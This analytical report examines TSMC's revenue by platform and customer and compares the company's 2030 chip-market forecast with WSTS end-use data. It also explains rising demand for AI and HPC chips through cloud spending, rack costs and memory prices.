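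TSMC publishes the shares as whole percentages, so each could be off by up to half a percentage point. This is equivalent to $0.17 billion in the earlier quarter and $0.23 billion in the later one, so the change in revenue between them could be off by up to $0.40 billion. HPC revenue therefore grew by between $12.5 billion and $13.3 billion, or 92% to 98% of the total increase. Smartphone revenue was about flat, with a change somewhere between a 5% fall and a 3% rise.

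The choice of currency affects these figures more than rounding does. TSMC's revenue grew 41.2% in US dollars but 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars, because the local currency weakened from about 29.9 to 32 per US dollar. In New Taiwan dollars, smartphone revenue rose by about 6% and HPC contributed 90% of the growth, compared with 95% in US dollars. US dollars are the better choice here because TSMC's market forecast also uses them.

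Flat revenue is also a poor measure of how many chips TSMC sold. If TSMC charges more for each wafer on a newer process node, the same revenue can come from fewer phones. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in July 2026 that rising component prices were hurting demand in consumer markets, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so a fall in volume is plausible.

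### Nvidia replaces Apple as the largest customer

In its accounts, TSMC lists every customer that supplies at least 10% of its revenue, using letters instead of names. Customer A's share rose from 12% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, while Customer B's fell from 22% to 17%.

Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia. A Taiwan News report, which user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum, cites as evidence an earlier interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had become TSMC's largest customer. According to the report, Nvidia overtook Apple. For the earlier years, the newsletter TechSoda took the percentages from TSMC's 2024 annual report and inferred the customers' names.

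| Year | Largest customer | Second-largest customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23% (probably Apple) | under 10% |
| 2023 | 25% (probably Apple) | 11% (probably Nvidia) |
| 2024 | 22% (probably Apple) | 12% (probably Nvidia) |
| 2025 | 19% (Nvidia) | 17% (probably Apple) |

The customer ranking changed three years after the platform ranking, which makes sense if Apple was the leading customer both before and after high-performance computing overtook smartphones in 2022.

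Nvidia overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025. Apple's payments to TSMC rose 3%, from NT$624 billion to NT$645 billion, while Nvidia's payments more than doubled, from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion. Nvidia's increase accounted for 41% of TSMC's growth that year. It also accounted for about half of the growth in HPC sales, assuming that nearly everything Nvidia buys is an HPC chip.

Nvidia accounted for at most a third of HPC revenue in 2025. The rest came from products such as other accelerators, server and PC processors, and networking chips, which TSMC's platform figures don't separate. heise online's *Chip manufacturing* attributes the growth in late 2025 mainly to AI accelerators such as Nvidia's and AMD's. That is likely right, but the 58% figure doesn't show it.

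TSMC's smartphone revenue grew by NT$106 billion in 2025, while Apple's total payments to TSMC grew by only NT$21 billion. Unless Apple sharply cut its orders for Mac and tablet chips, most of the smartphone growth must have come from other phone-chip designers, such as Qualcomm and MediaTek.

TSMC's ten largest customers supplied 76% of its revenue in 2024, up from 68% in 2022, according to TechSoda. One customer's product plans can therefore shift the platform shares by several percentage points, which is much less likely in the chip market as a whole.

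### Why TSMC's mix is not the industry's

For several reasons, TSMC's quarterly platform shares don't work as an early reading of the whole market.

TSMC's revenue shares are based on manufacturing fees. They would match the shares of its customers' chip sales only if TSMC received the same fraction of the selling price for every kind of chip, which it almost certainly doesn't. If, for illustration, it received 20 cents of each dollar spent on accelerators and 40 cents of each dollar spent on phone processors, equal revenue from the two would mean that buyers spent twice as much on accelerators. Because accelerators sell at a high premium, HPC probably makes up a smaller share of TSMC's revenue than of its customers' sales.

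Forecasters also have to assign a price to Apple's processors, which have no market price because Apple sells them only inside its own products.

TSMC also makes almost no commodity memory, the standard chips that phones, PCs and servers all need. If TSMC meets its fourth-quarter forecast of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, its revenue will grow 43–45% for the year, more than the 30–40% that Nenni expected in April. Yet by WSTS's December figures, that revenue would equal about 10% of the chip market, down from 15%, because memory sales are growing so much faster. Memory prices can therefore change the market's mix of sales without directly changing TSMC's.

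TSMC makes the leading AI accelerators, and Wei said in July that almost all designers of data-centre processors were also its customers, whichever of the main chip architectures they used. TSMC is much weaker in cars and connected devices. Those products use many older and cheaper chips, often from companies with their own factories, whereas TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from 7-nanometre and newer processes.

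The effect is visible when TSMC's revenue in each year stands next to the forecast for 2030 that it made in the same year.

| Year | HPC: TSMC's revenue | HPC: 2030 market forecast | Smartphones: TSMC's revenue | Smartphones: 2030 market forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 43% | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 2025 | 58% | 45% | 29% | 25% |
| 2026 (nine months) | about 65% | 55% | about 23% | 20% |

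HPC has made up a larger share of TSMC's own revenue than of its market forecast every time. Smartphones have also made up a larger share. Everything else makes up a smaller share, at 11% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 compared with 25% of the forecast market.

If we compare only HPC and smartphones, TSMC's sales mix is closer to the forecast's than the HPC shares of 68% and 55% suggest. The forecast has $2.75 of HPC sales for each dollar of smartphone sales in 2030. TSMC's ratio was just under $2 in 2025, passed the forecast's in the second quarter of 2026 at $3.00, and reached about $3.24 in the third. Most of the 13-point gap in HPC's share therefore comes from how little TSMC sells for cars, connected devices and the smaller categories. The fees and the missing memory distort this ratio too, so it can't be used to show that the market is ahead of schedule.

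## The whole chip market by use, from PCs to phones to data centres

Across all chipmakers, the sales mix TSMC forecasts for 2030 is close to the one the market probably already had in 2025. Computing chips, by TSMC's broad definition, made up between 44% and 59% of worldwide sales in 2025, and the forecast for 2030 is 55%. Smartphones made up between 15% and 26%, and the forecast is 20%. But from 2013 to 2024, computing's share was probably never above about 50%.

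These ranges are wide because the best public record of past sales, the yearly WSTS end-use survey, uses different categories from TSMC's. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of US chipmakers, publishes the survey's main results.

### How the survey sorts chips

The shares for each use are partly estimates. Chipmakers in the survey report their shipments in dollars by end use, and WSTS adds an estimate for those that don't take part, according to SIA. A company that sells through distributors may also not know exactly where its chips end up.

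The survey divides the chip market into six uses: computers, communications, automotive, consumer electronics, industrial and government (which includes the military). Computers and communications are the two largest categories and the hardest to compare with TSMC's. Statista, a data portal, describes computers as covering everything from computer memory to data-centre chips, and communications as smartphones, tablets and other wireless and wired devices. A fall in chip sales for PCs can therefore hide a rise in those for data centres, and the communications figures combine phones with network equipment.

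| Year | Chip market | Computers | Communications | Automotive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $306bn | 34.0% | 32.5% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| 2014 | $336bn | 30.6% | 34.4% | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| 2015 | about $336bn | 29.7% | 34.1% | 10.3% | 25.8% |
| 2016 | $339bn | 29.5% | 31.5% | 11.6% | 27.4% |
| 2018 | $469bn | 30.8% | 32.4% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
| 2019 | $412bn | 28.5% | 33.0% | 12.2% | 26.5% |
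| 2020 | $440bn | 32.3% | 31.2% | about 12% | about 24% |
| 2022 | $574bn | 26% | 30% | 14% | 30% |
| 2023 | $527bn | 25% | 32% | 17% | 26% |
| 2024 | $631bn | 34.9% | 33.0% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $796bn | 44–47% | 25–31% | 10–11% | 15–17% |

"Everything else" combines consumer electronics, industrial and government. Multiplying a share by the market total gives the dollar figures used below.

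### Which use led the market

Computers were still the largest use of chips in 2013, with communications almost level, according to Design & Reuse's *Computers Remain Top Semiconductor End Use Market in 2013; Communications Growing Fast* (2014). The exact 2013 shares can be calculated from SIA's *What End Use Applications Drove Semiconductor Sales in 2014?* (2015), which gives each use's share for 2014 and its change from the year before. The changes must be in percentage points, because subtracting them from the 2014 shares gives five 2013 shares that add up to exactly 100%.

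Communications became the largest end use for chips for the first time in 2014 and kept the lead through 2019. SIA credited smartphones and tablets. But after six years of growth, communications' share stopped rising in 2015, according to SIA's *What End-Use Applications Drove Semiconductor Sales in 2015?* (2016), and in 2016 it fell by 2.6 points. Semiconductor For You's *Communications and PC top semicon markets by end use in 2016* (2017) reports that cars and industrial equipment gained the most that year.

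For the next few years, the order depended a good deal on memory. Computers came within two percentage points of communications in 2018, according to SIA's *Semiconductor Demand Drivers Increase Across the Board in 2018* (2019). Memory prices then dropped, and in 2019 sales fell 18.7% for computer chips and 10.5% for communications chips, according to SIA's *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2020). Computers probably regained the lead in 2020, when many people worked and studied from home, but the margin in SIA's *2021 Factbook* (2021) is only about one percentage point.

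Chip sales for cars and industry had their best years soon after. Casanova, then SIA's director of industry statistics, called the change in 2022 "a marked shift" (*Chip Sales Rise in 2022, Especially to Auto, Industrial, Consumer Markets*). Computers and communications had historically made up about two thirds of sales, but their share was 56% in SIA's *2023 Factbook* (2023). By 2023, cars accounted for 17% of the market, their highest share in the table, and computers for only 25% (SIA's *2024 Factbook* (2024)).

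Computers' share of chip sales then rose from 25% in 2023 to 34.9% in 2024. The shares in SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025) imply that sales of chips for computers grew by about two thirds, from $132 billion to $220 billion. Sales of memory of all kinds rose 79% in the same year, so part of the increase was a rebound from a bad 2023.

The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that chips for generative AI, including processors, memory, power chips and data-centre networking chips, brought in more than $125 billion in 2024. Subtracting $125 billion from the computer category's $220 billion leaves about $95 billion for PCs, ordinary servers and the rest of the category. The whole category brought in $104 billion in 2013. The subtraction is rough because chipmakers may report some of the networking chips under communications, but it suggests that AI accounts for nearly all the growth in computer chips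 since 2013. It supports the "AI" part of Zhang's claim better than TSMC's own segment figures do.

### The 2025 baseline

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) gives 2025 growth rates for three of the six uses: more than 60% for computers, 15% for government and 5% for industrial. Applying these rates to the 2024 figures leaves a fairly narrow range for the other three.

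Growth of "more than 60%" from $220bn puts chip sales for computers at a minimum of $352bn, or 44% of the market. If growth is below 70%, the upper limit is $374bn, or 47%. Industrial and government uses account for about $63bn. That leaves $359bn to $381bn for communications, cars and consumer electronics, compared with $351bn in 2024.

Communications, cars and consumer electronics together grew by only 2% to 9% in a year when the market grew 26%. Separating communications from the other two requires an assumption. If combined chip sales for cars and consumer electronics changed by between a 5% fall and a 10% rise, chip sales for communications were between $202 billion and $245 billion.

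Computing was well ahead of phones across the industry in 2025. The lowest figure for computers is more than $100 billion above the highest figure for all of communications, which includes more than phones. Computers also accounted for at least 80% of the market's growth that year. WSTS attributes the growth in computing to continued investment in data centres and AI computing.

### Were smartphones the main source of growth?

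WSTS's figures for the ten years to 2025 don't support Zhang's statement that smartphones were the main driver of growth, though its figures for a decade ending before the AI boom come closer to doing so.

| Contribution to growth | 2013–2023 | 2014–2024 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in yearly sales | $221bn | $295bn | $460bn |
| Computers | 13% | 40% | 55–60% |
| Communications | 31% | 31% | 19–28% |
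| Automotive | 27% | 15% | 9–12% |
| Everything else | 29% | 13% | 8–10% |

Between 2015 and 2025, computers accounted for more than half of the chip market's growth and communications for at most 28%. This result does not depend on the exact estimate for 2025. Communications' share of the market fell over the decade, so its share of the growth must be below its 2025 market share, which was at most 31%.

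The decade to 2023 is the period most favourable to Zhang. Communications contributed 31% of the growth, more than any other use, but phones are only part of that, and cars contributed 27%. For phones alone to have contributed more than cars, they would have had to supply over about 87% of communications' growth. That is possible, though it leaves very little for tablets, base stations and other communications equipment. The starting year also matters, because between 2015 and 2023 cars contributed 29% and communications 28%.

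A window that ends in 2023 also slightly understates both computers and phones, because both need a lot of memory and memory sales fell 29% that year. Ending in 2024 removes most of this problem, but by then computers are ahead with 40%.

Zhang's statement fits an earlier period much better. From 2013 to 2014, communications supplied 54% of the market's growth, while computer chip sales fell slightly. *Computer segment as the largest end-use market for ICs* (Semiconductor For You, 2019) reports a finding by the research firm IC Insights that communications' share of integrated-circuit sales rose from 18.5% in 1998 to about 36% in 2018. Integrated circuits make up most of the chip market, which also includes products such as single transistors. Since its share rose, communications must have supplied more than 36% of the growth in integrated-circuit sales over those twenty years.

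Growth in sales of integrated circuits for mobile phones had already slowed by 2015, to just 1% that year and 2% in 2016, according to figures in Semiconductor Digest. At its 2026 symposium, TSMC presented the industry's history as a series of waves, from PCs to the internet, smartphones and now AI, Nenni reports. In the WSTS data, the smartphone wave is visible until about 2014 and the AI wave from 2024. In the years between, no single use dominated growth, and chips for cars contributed about as much to it as chips for all communications equipment.

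### Converting WSTS's uses into TSMC's segments

To compare the survey with the 2030 forecast, some products have to move from one category to another.

| TSMC segment | Nearest WSTS use | Add | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | Computers | Tablets, base stations and high-speed networking, mostly from communications; game consoles, probably from consumer | Possibly printers and other peripherals |
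| Smartphones | Communications | Little or nothing | Tablets, base stations, network equipment, other wireless devices |
| Automotive | Automotive | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Internet of Things | None | Parts of consumer and industrial | |
| Everything else | Consumer, industrial and government | | Connected devices and game consoles |

Almost every correction moves sales towards AI and HPC, so the computer category is roughly a lower limit for TSMC's AI and HPC segment, and the communications category is roughly an upper limit for smartphones.

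WSTS's headline figures don't separate phones from the rest of communications. Phones presumably make up most of that category, and the ranges here assume a share of 60% to 85%, which is a judgement. Each ten-point change in that share moves a little over $20 billion out of one segment and mostly into the other.

Smartphone chip sales in 2025 were between about $120 billion (60% of $202 billion) and $210 billion (85% of $245 billion). For AI and HPC, the range is about $350 billion to $470 billion. The lower figure covers the computer category alone. The upper figure includes $374 billion for computers, up to about $90 billion for all communications equipment other than phones, and up to $10 billion for consoles.

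| Segment | Estimated share in 2025 | TSMC's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | 44–59% | 55% |
| Smartphones | 15–26% | 20% |
| Automotive | 10–11% | 10% |
| Internet of Things and everything else | 14–17% | 15% |

All four shares in TSMC's 2030 forecast fall inside the 2025 ranges, but the ranges for the two large segments are too wide to show whether the market had already reached the 2030 mix. If the true 2025 share for AI and HPC was 45%, the forecast of 55% implies a gain of ten points. Still, a reader who thinks 55% means a very different industry is probably comparing it with the market of several years ago.

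The same conversion puts AI and HPC at 34–49% in 2013 and 35–50% in 2024, so the 55% forecast for 2030 would be higher than in any year of the table before 2025. The 20% forecast for smartphones would be slightly below their 2014 range of 21–29%, if phones made up a similar part of communications then. A fall in the smartphone share between 2025 and 2030 is much less certain. The share would fall only if phones accounted for more than about $159 billion of chip sales in 2025, which is near the middle of the estimated range.

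Since the mid-2010s, computing has taken share from more than phones. Consumer electronics, industrial equipment and government together fell from 24.6% of the market in 2014 to 15–17% in 2025. Communications lost about three to nine points, so the other three categories have probably lost at least as much share to computing as phones have.

Under TSMC's definitions, phones very likely never outsold computing, although communications ranked first in WSTS's data for most of the years from 2014 to 2023. Integrated-circuit sales for mobile phones passed those for standard PCs in 2013, but in 2015 and 2016 they were still slightly below the combined total for PCs and tablets, according to Semiconductor Digest, which carried a forecast that phones would take the lead in 2017. TSMC's HPC segment is broader still, because it also covers servers. So HPC was already ahead of smartphones in the wider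 market when it overtook them in TSMC's own revenue in 2022.

### The growth each segment needs by 2030

The yearly growth that takes a segment from its 2025 sales to its 2030 forecast is

(end value ÷ start value)^(1/5) − 1.

The AI and HPC market would have to grow by (825 ÷ 350)^(1/5) − 1, or about 19%, a year to rise from $350 billion to $825 billion in five years. Starting from $470 billion, it would have to grow 12% a year. The last column below shows how fast the closest WSTS use category grew in the ten years to 2024.

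| Segment | 2025 sales (estimate) | 2030 forecast | Yearly growth needed | Past yearly growth, 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | $350–470bn | $825bn | 12–19% | 8% (computers) |
| Smartphones | $120–210bn | $300bn | 7–20% | 6% (communications) |
| Automotive | $76–88bn | $150bn | 11–15% | 9% |
| Internet of Things and everything else | $112–132bn | $225bn | 11–15% | 4% |
| Whole market | $796bn | $1,500bn | 13.5% | 6.5% |

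The Internet of Things has no growth rate of its own because the survey has no such category to start from.

To meet TSMC's forecast, every segment has to grow faster than the closest WSTS category did in the past decade. That includes smartphones, which is perhaps the least expected result, since the forecast sounds pessimistic about them. To reach $300 billion, phone chip sales would have to outgrow the communications category's past rate even from the highest starting estimate. From the middle of the range, about $160 billion, they would have to grow by 13% a year. Higher prices can account for some of that growth without any increase in the number of phones, and the 2026 rise in memory prices has presumably already done so.

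If the forecast is right, AI and HPC would be the largest source of the chip market's growth from 2025 to 2030 even from the least favourable starting point, which the 55% alone could not establish. Across the ranges, they would supply between half and two thirds of that growth, and smartphones between 13% and 26%. Zhang's claim about the coming years is therefore better supported than his claim about the last ten.

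Growth is unlikely to follow any of these rates from year to year. In August, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, by SIA's director of market research (LaRocca, 2026), gave WSTS's forecast for 2026 as $1.5 trillion, which would leave no growth over the next four years if the market ended at TSMC's figure. WSTS raised that forecast to $1.8 trillion on 1 December, Libnanews reported, and sales would then have to shrink by 4–5% a year to reach TSMC's figure. If sales in 2030 are $2 trillion and the shares hold, the whole market's annual growth rate from 2025 rises to 20%, while AI and HPC need 19–26% and smartphones 14–27%. The order of the segments stays the same at any total, because a segment outgrows the market only if its share rises.

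## Why the share of AI and high-performance computing is rising

Sales of AI and high-performance computing chips would have to grow by 12–19% a year from 2025 to reach TSMC's 2030 figure. They are currently growing much faster because cloud companies are buying far more AI servers and the memory in each server costs several times what it did in 2025. Higher memory prices account for more of the 2026 sales growth than the increase in the number of chips sold.

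### From data-centre budgets to equipment

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their combined capital investment exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Based on the companies' early hints, Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027. But their spending has grown faster than the cash coming in, and their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion over the latest twelve months.

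Only part of this spending goes on chips, since a data centre also needs land, a building, power and cooling. Google put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter into servers and networking equipment. Microsoft spent about three quarters of its $45.2 billion on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*), up from 66% in the previous three quarters (ServerNews, *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*). Microsoft includes higher memory and storage costs in this spending, so rising prices may explain some of the shift towards equipment.

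The research firm Bernstein reached a similar proportion by adding up the costs of a data centre's parts. In *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, 卜 reports Bernstein's June 2026 estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's newest machines would cost about $47.3 billion. The machines would account for $32.3 billion of that, or 68%.

### The chips in one rack

Nvidia sells its large AI systems as racks, cabinets in which dozens of GPUs work as one computer. The Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Bernstein priced one at about $9.1 million at the memory prices it expected for 2027, when it thought Nvidia would ship the rack in volume. The chip content below comes from Bernstein's estimate, and the memory capacities come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

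| Part | Estimated cost | Share of chip content |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs, about $55,000 each | $3.96 million | 51% |
| HBM for the GPUs, 20.7 terabytes at about $53 per gigabyte | $1.09 million | 14% |
| 36 Vera CPUs, about $5,000 each | $0.18 million | 2% |
| Ordinary memory for the CPUs, 54 terabytes | $0.80 million | 10% |
| Flash storage | $1.28 million | 16% |
| Network switches | $0.45 million | 6% |
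| All chips | $7.76 million | 100% |

The remaining $1.3 million, approximately, pays for cables, cooling, power supplies and other parts. The switch prices cover whole devices, so the chips in them are worth somewhat less than the prices in the table. Chips make up 80% of the rack's price if the switches aren't counted as chips, and 85% if they are.

The GPU and CPU prices are the best-supported part of the estimate because the bank Morgan Stanley arrived at the same figures. According to Tom's Hardware, it put the whole rack at only $7.8 million, with about $2 million for memory. Bernstein put memory and storage at $3.2 million, and that difference explains nearly all of the gap between the two totals. HBM is especially hard to price. At Bernstein's June going rate of $16.60 per gigabyte, the rack's HBM would cost $0.34 million, less than a third of the figure in the table.

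Both estimates list HBM separately from the GPU, although Nvidia sells them in one package. The table therefore counts the memory only once, if the $55,000 excludes it.

The rack's contents help estimate how much of the cloud budgets goes to chips. If 65–75% of data-centre spending buys equipment, and chips are 80–85% of the equipment's price, each dollar spent buys 52 to 64 cents' worth of chips. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment fell outside its cloud division. Excluding that share of Amazon's budget, the four companies' 2026 budgets would buy roughly $330 billion to $420 billion of chips. This estimate is crude because it treats every equipment purchase as a Vera Rubin rack at next year's memory prices.

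Still, the result seems plausible. Gartner expects what it calls the AI data centre ecosystem to account for 36.5% of chip sales in 2026, or $568 billion based on its forecast for total sales. Smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and governments also buy AI servers, so this figure should be well above the four companies' own purchases.

Gartner forecasts that the same category will take more than 53% of the market in 2030. TSMC's forecast of 55% is for a broader segment that also includes PCs, consoles and ordinary servers, and two percentage points of the market would hardly cover those products. If Gartner is right about AI data centres, the share by TSMC's definition would probably be in the high 50s.

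### More money per rack, and more computing per dollar

The previous Nvidia rack, the GB300 NVL72, costs about $4 million by Morgan Stanley's estimate. It also holds 72 GPUs. A cloud company that moved from the older rack to the newer one, and raised its budget by 84% at the same time, would end up with slightly fewer racks than before:

1.84 × 4 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.94.

So a large rise in spending needn't mean a large rise in the number of accelerators. Of the $3.8 million difference between the two racks, the GPUs account for about $1.4 million and memory for about $1.6 million. (Wccftech gives the increases as 57% for the GPUs and 435% for memory.)

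Bernstein credits the new rack with 3.5 times the computing speed of its predecessor, measured in a low-precision number format common in AI. Buyers therefore pay much more per rack or per GPU but 35–44% less per unit of computing, depending on which estimate of the rack's price is right. Only the dollars spent count toward the segment's share of the market.

### How many accelerators, and how much silicon

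By Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can hold about 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, or 256,000 GPUs. If the four cloud companies spent $720 billion entirely on data centres of this kind, they would get about 15 gigawatts and 3.9 million GPUs. Their actual spending is more varied. Google, for example, also installs its own accelerators, and much of the money goes on buildings that will get their servers later.

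TSMC's own measure is wafers. It expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, according to The Standard, which carried the details from the company's May presentation. That works out at 82% a year:

11^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.82.

The same presentation put growth in TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processors to HBM, at more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. The two rates are consistent, as expected if nearly every accelerator wafer ends up in such a package. This is the best evidence that the AI boom involves much more silicon, and not only Nvidia's pricing. However, capacity started from a low base, because 2022 was before most of the spending on generative AI.

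Each accelerator uses more silicon than it used to, so an 11-fold rise in wafers means fewer than 11 times as many accelerators. A chip printer can expose only a little over eight square centimetres at once, an area called a reticle. To make a larger processor, designers have to put several pieces of silicon, called dies, side by side on a base that carries the wiring between them. Nenni reports that TSMC plans to enlarge this base from 3.3 reticles to more than 14 by 2029, with room for up to 24 stacks of HBM. In October, C.C. Wei said that TSMC was already producing five-reticle packages in volume and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%*.

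The extra memory stacks alone could add a lot of value. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks holding 288 gigabytes in total, which would cost about $15,000 at Bernstein's expected price. Twenty-four stacks of the same size would cost about $46,000, not far below what Nvidia charges for the GPU. TSMC also expects the number of computing transistors in one package to rise by up to 48 times between 2024 and 2029, while the base becomes only about four times larger. Most of the increase must therefore come from newer process nodes and stacking dies, both of which cost more per unit of area.

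Early estimates also suggest that HBM is not what makes NVIDIA's next rack so expensive. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, puts the HBM at $1.5 million, or about 7% of the rack's price, compared with 12% in Bernstein's estimate for the current rack.

Larger packages are also harder to make in quantity. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, according to LSEG's transcript. Sales of accelerators in 2026 therefore reflect how many TSMC and its suppliers could make. Demand at current prices may well be higher than those sales, but it may also be lower than the orders suggest. Asked how TSMC judges the orders, Wei said he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so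 that its chips don't end up in a warehouse. By October it had sent its own teams to look at construction and power supply at sites in the United States.

### TSMC's growth rate for accelerators

In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Growth of 55% a year would multiply that revenue by about nine over five years, and growth of 59% would multiply it by about ten.

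In July, an analyst asked whether the growth rate TSMC gave for AI accelerators in January had changed. Wei said growth was "stronger than what we said before" but declined to give a number because it kept increasing. In his prepared remarks in October, he again described AI demand as very strong but gave no new rate for accelerators.

TSMC's guidance to investors that its accelerator revenue would grow about 55% a year is hard to reconcile with its 2030 forecast. Deloitte estimated that sales of generative AI chips, including their memory and networking, were more than $125 billion in 2024. If three quarters of this was accelerators and the memory packaged with them, and those sales also grew 55% a year, they would reach about $840 billion in 2029. That is more than the $825 billion TSMC forecasts for the entire AI and HPC segment in 2030. The three quarters is a guess, and chip designers'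 sales may not grow as fast as their payments to TSMC. But the guidance seems more optimistic than the market forecast TSMC showed customers three months later.

### From training models to running them

Training a model takes a great deal of computing in one long job. Each inference request takes little, but the total grows with the number of requests users make and the work each one involves. Zhang could therefore expect inference to move far ahead of training by 2030 without expecting training to fall.

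AI agents increase the amount of computing per request. A chatbot typically answers a question and stops, but an agent carries out a task in steps. It may search for a document, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The steps that involve the model use accelerators, while running programs, searching files and querying databases mostly take place on CPUs, so a long task keeps both kinds of processor busy.

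Wei described this in July as a "resurgence in the role of CPUs" and said it created demand on top of demand for accelerators. In October he named networking chips as another growing source of demand. Microsoft's plans are consistent with his account. Sawalka (2026), in *Can Microsoft Stock Sustain Margins as AI Data Center Spending Climbs?*, reports that the company expects its spending to accelerate, primarily on CPUs, partly because of the cost of memory and storage.

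The effect shows up in WSTS's forecasts for microprocessors and related chips, a category it calls "micro". WSTS (2025) expected these sales to grow by 13.9% in 2026. By June, WSTS (2026) had raised the figure to 19.8%. UDN's *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (2026) reports that the forecast rose again in December, to 27%, with a further 33% growth expected in 2027. The category also includes the small controllers in cars and appliances, so it isn't a precise measure of server CPU sales. But the other uses of these chips seem unlikely to explain two upward revisions in a year.

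CPUs themselves account for little of the spending on chips. CPU growth of 27% adds about $23 billion to a market that WSTS expects to grow by $1,008 billion, and CPUs make up only 2% of the chip content in the Vera Rubin rack. But each CPU in the rack comes with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, worth about $22,000 by Bernstein's figures, more than four times the price of the CPU. When a data centre adds processors for agents in this form, most of the money goes to memory.

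CPUs and accelerators also compete for the same factories. Wei said in July that both use the same leading-edge processes, and that TSMC was working with customers to decide how to divide the wafers between them. In the short run, more CPUs can mean fewer GPUs. TSMC counts both as HPC, so the split affects the segment's total only if their prices differ.

### Why memory became so expensive

WSTS's successive forecasts for the same year show how sudden the rise in memory prices was.

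| Forecast made in | Memory sales in 2026 | All other chips | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $295 billion | $681 billion | $975 billion |
| June 2026 | $804 billion | $707 billion | $1,511 billion |
| December 2026 | $1,023 billion | $780 billion | $1,803 billion |

Within twelve months, WSTS raised its forecast for the 2026 semiconductor market by $828 billion, and memory accounted for 88% of the increase. Its forecast for all other semiconductors rose by 15%, which would have been a big revision in a normal year.

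WSTS attributes the growth in memory revenue to demand for fast, high-capacity memory for AI data centres and a steep rise in average selling prices. The demand largely explains the price rise. HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory that PCs, phones and ordinary servers also use. When a memory maker switches part of a factory to HBM, it makes less ordinary DRAM, and a gigabyte of HBM takes up more of a wafer than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. AI servers therefore reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM through their use of HBM, and they also use a lot of ordinary DRAM themselves, including 54 terabytes in the Vera Rubin rack.

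Memory makers need years to build and equip the factories that would add supply. Until then, a shortage can end only if some buyers give up, and cloud companies with budgets in the hundreds of billions are the last to do so.

The price of ordinary memory then affects the price of HBM. By Bernstein's figures, the standard memory in the rack works out at about $15 per gigabyte, close to the $16.60 it gave for HBM in June. If memory makers can earn almost as much from standard memory, they have little reason to make HBM, which is harder to produce, unless its price rises a lot. This is probably one reason Bernstein expected the price of HBM to triple to $53.

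The shortage has spread to flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Its price rose about elevenfold from a low in April 2023 to May 2026, according to 卜. UDN's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026), citing Nikkei, links the latest growth to demand spreading from GPUs and HBM to CPUs and flash, as more of the computing goes into running models.

### How much of the 2026 growth is price

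Nenni attributed most of the market's 2026 growth to higher prices, but he was explaining growth of about 45%. WSTS now expects 127%, and its forecast doesn't give the number of chips, as Libnanews points out. One can still test his claim by estimating how much of the growth higher memory output could explain at most.

Memory sales are set to rise by $793 billion in 2026, from $230 billion. Shipping 25% more memory at 2025 prices would add about $58 billion. The rest would have to come from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive types such as HBM.

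| Assumed growth in memory output | Added sales at 2025 prices | Left for prices and the shift to dearer types | Share of the whole market's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $793 billion | 79% |
| 25% | $58 billion | $736 billion | 73% |
| 50% | $115 billion | $678 billion | 67% |
| 100% | $230 billion | $563 billion | 56% |

Memory prices alone would explain more than half of the market's growth unless memory makers had raised their output by more than about 126% in a year, and there is no sign of such an increase. SEMI (2026) expected spending on equipment for the main type of memory factory to rise by 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and by another 11% in 2027. Such spending mostly adds to output in later years, so it provides little direct evidence about output in 2026, but an industry doubling its output would surely be spending more.

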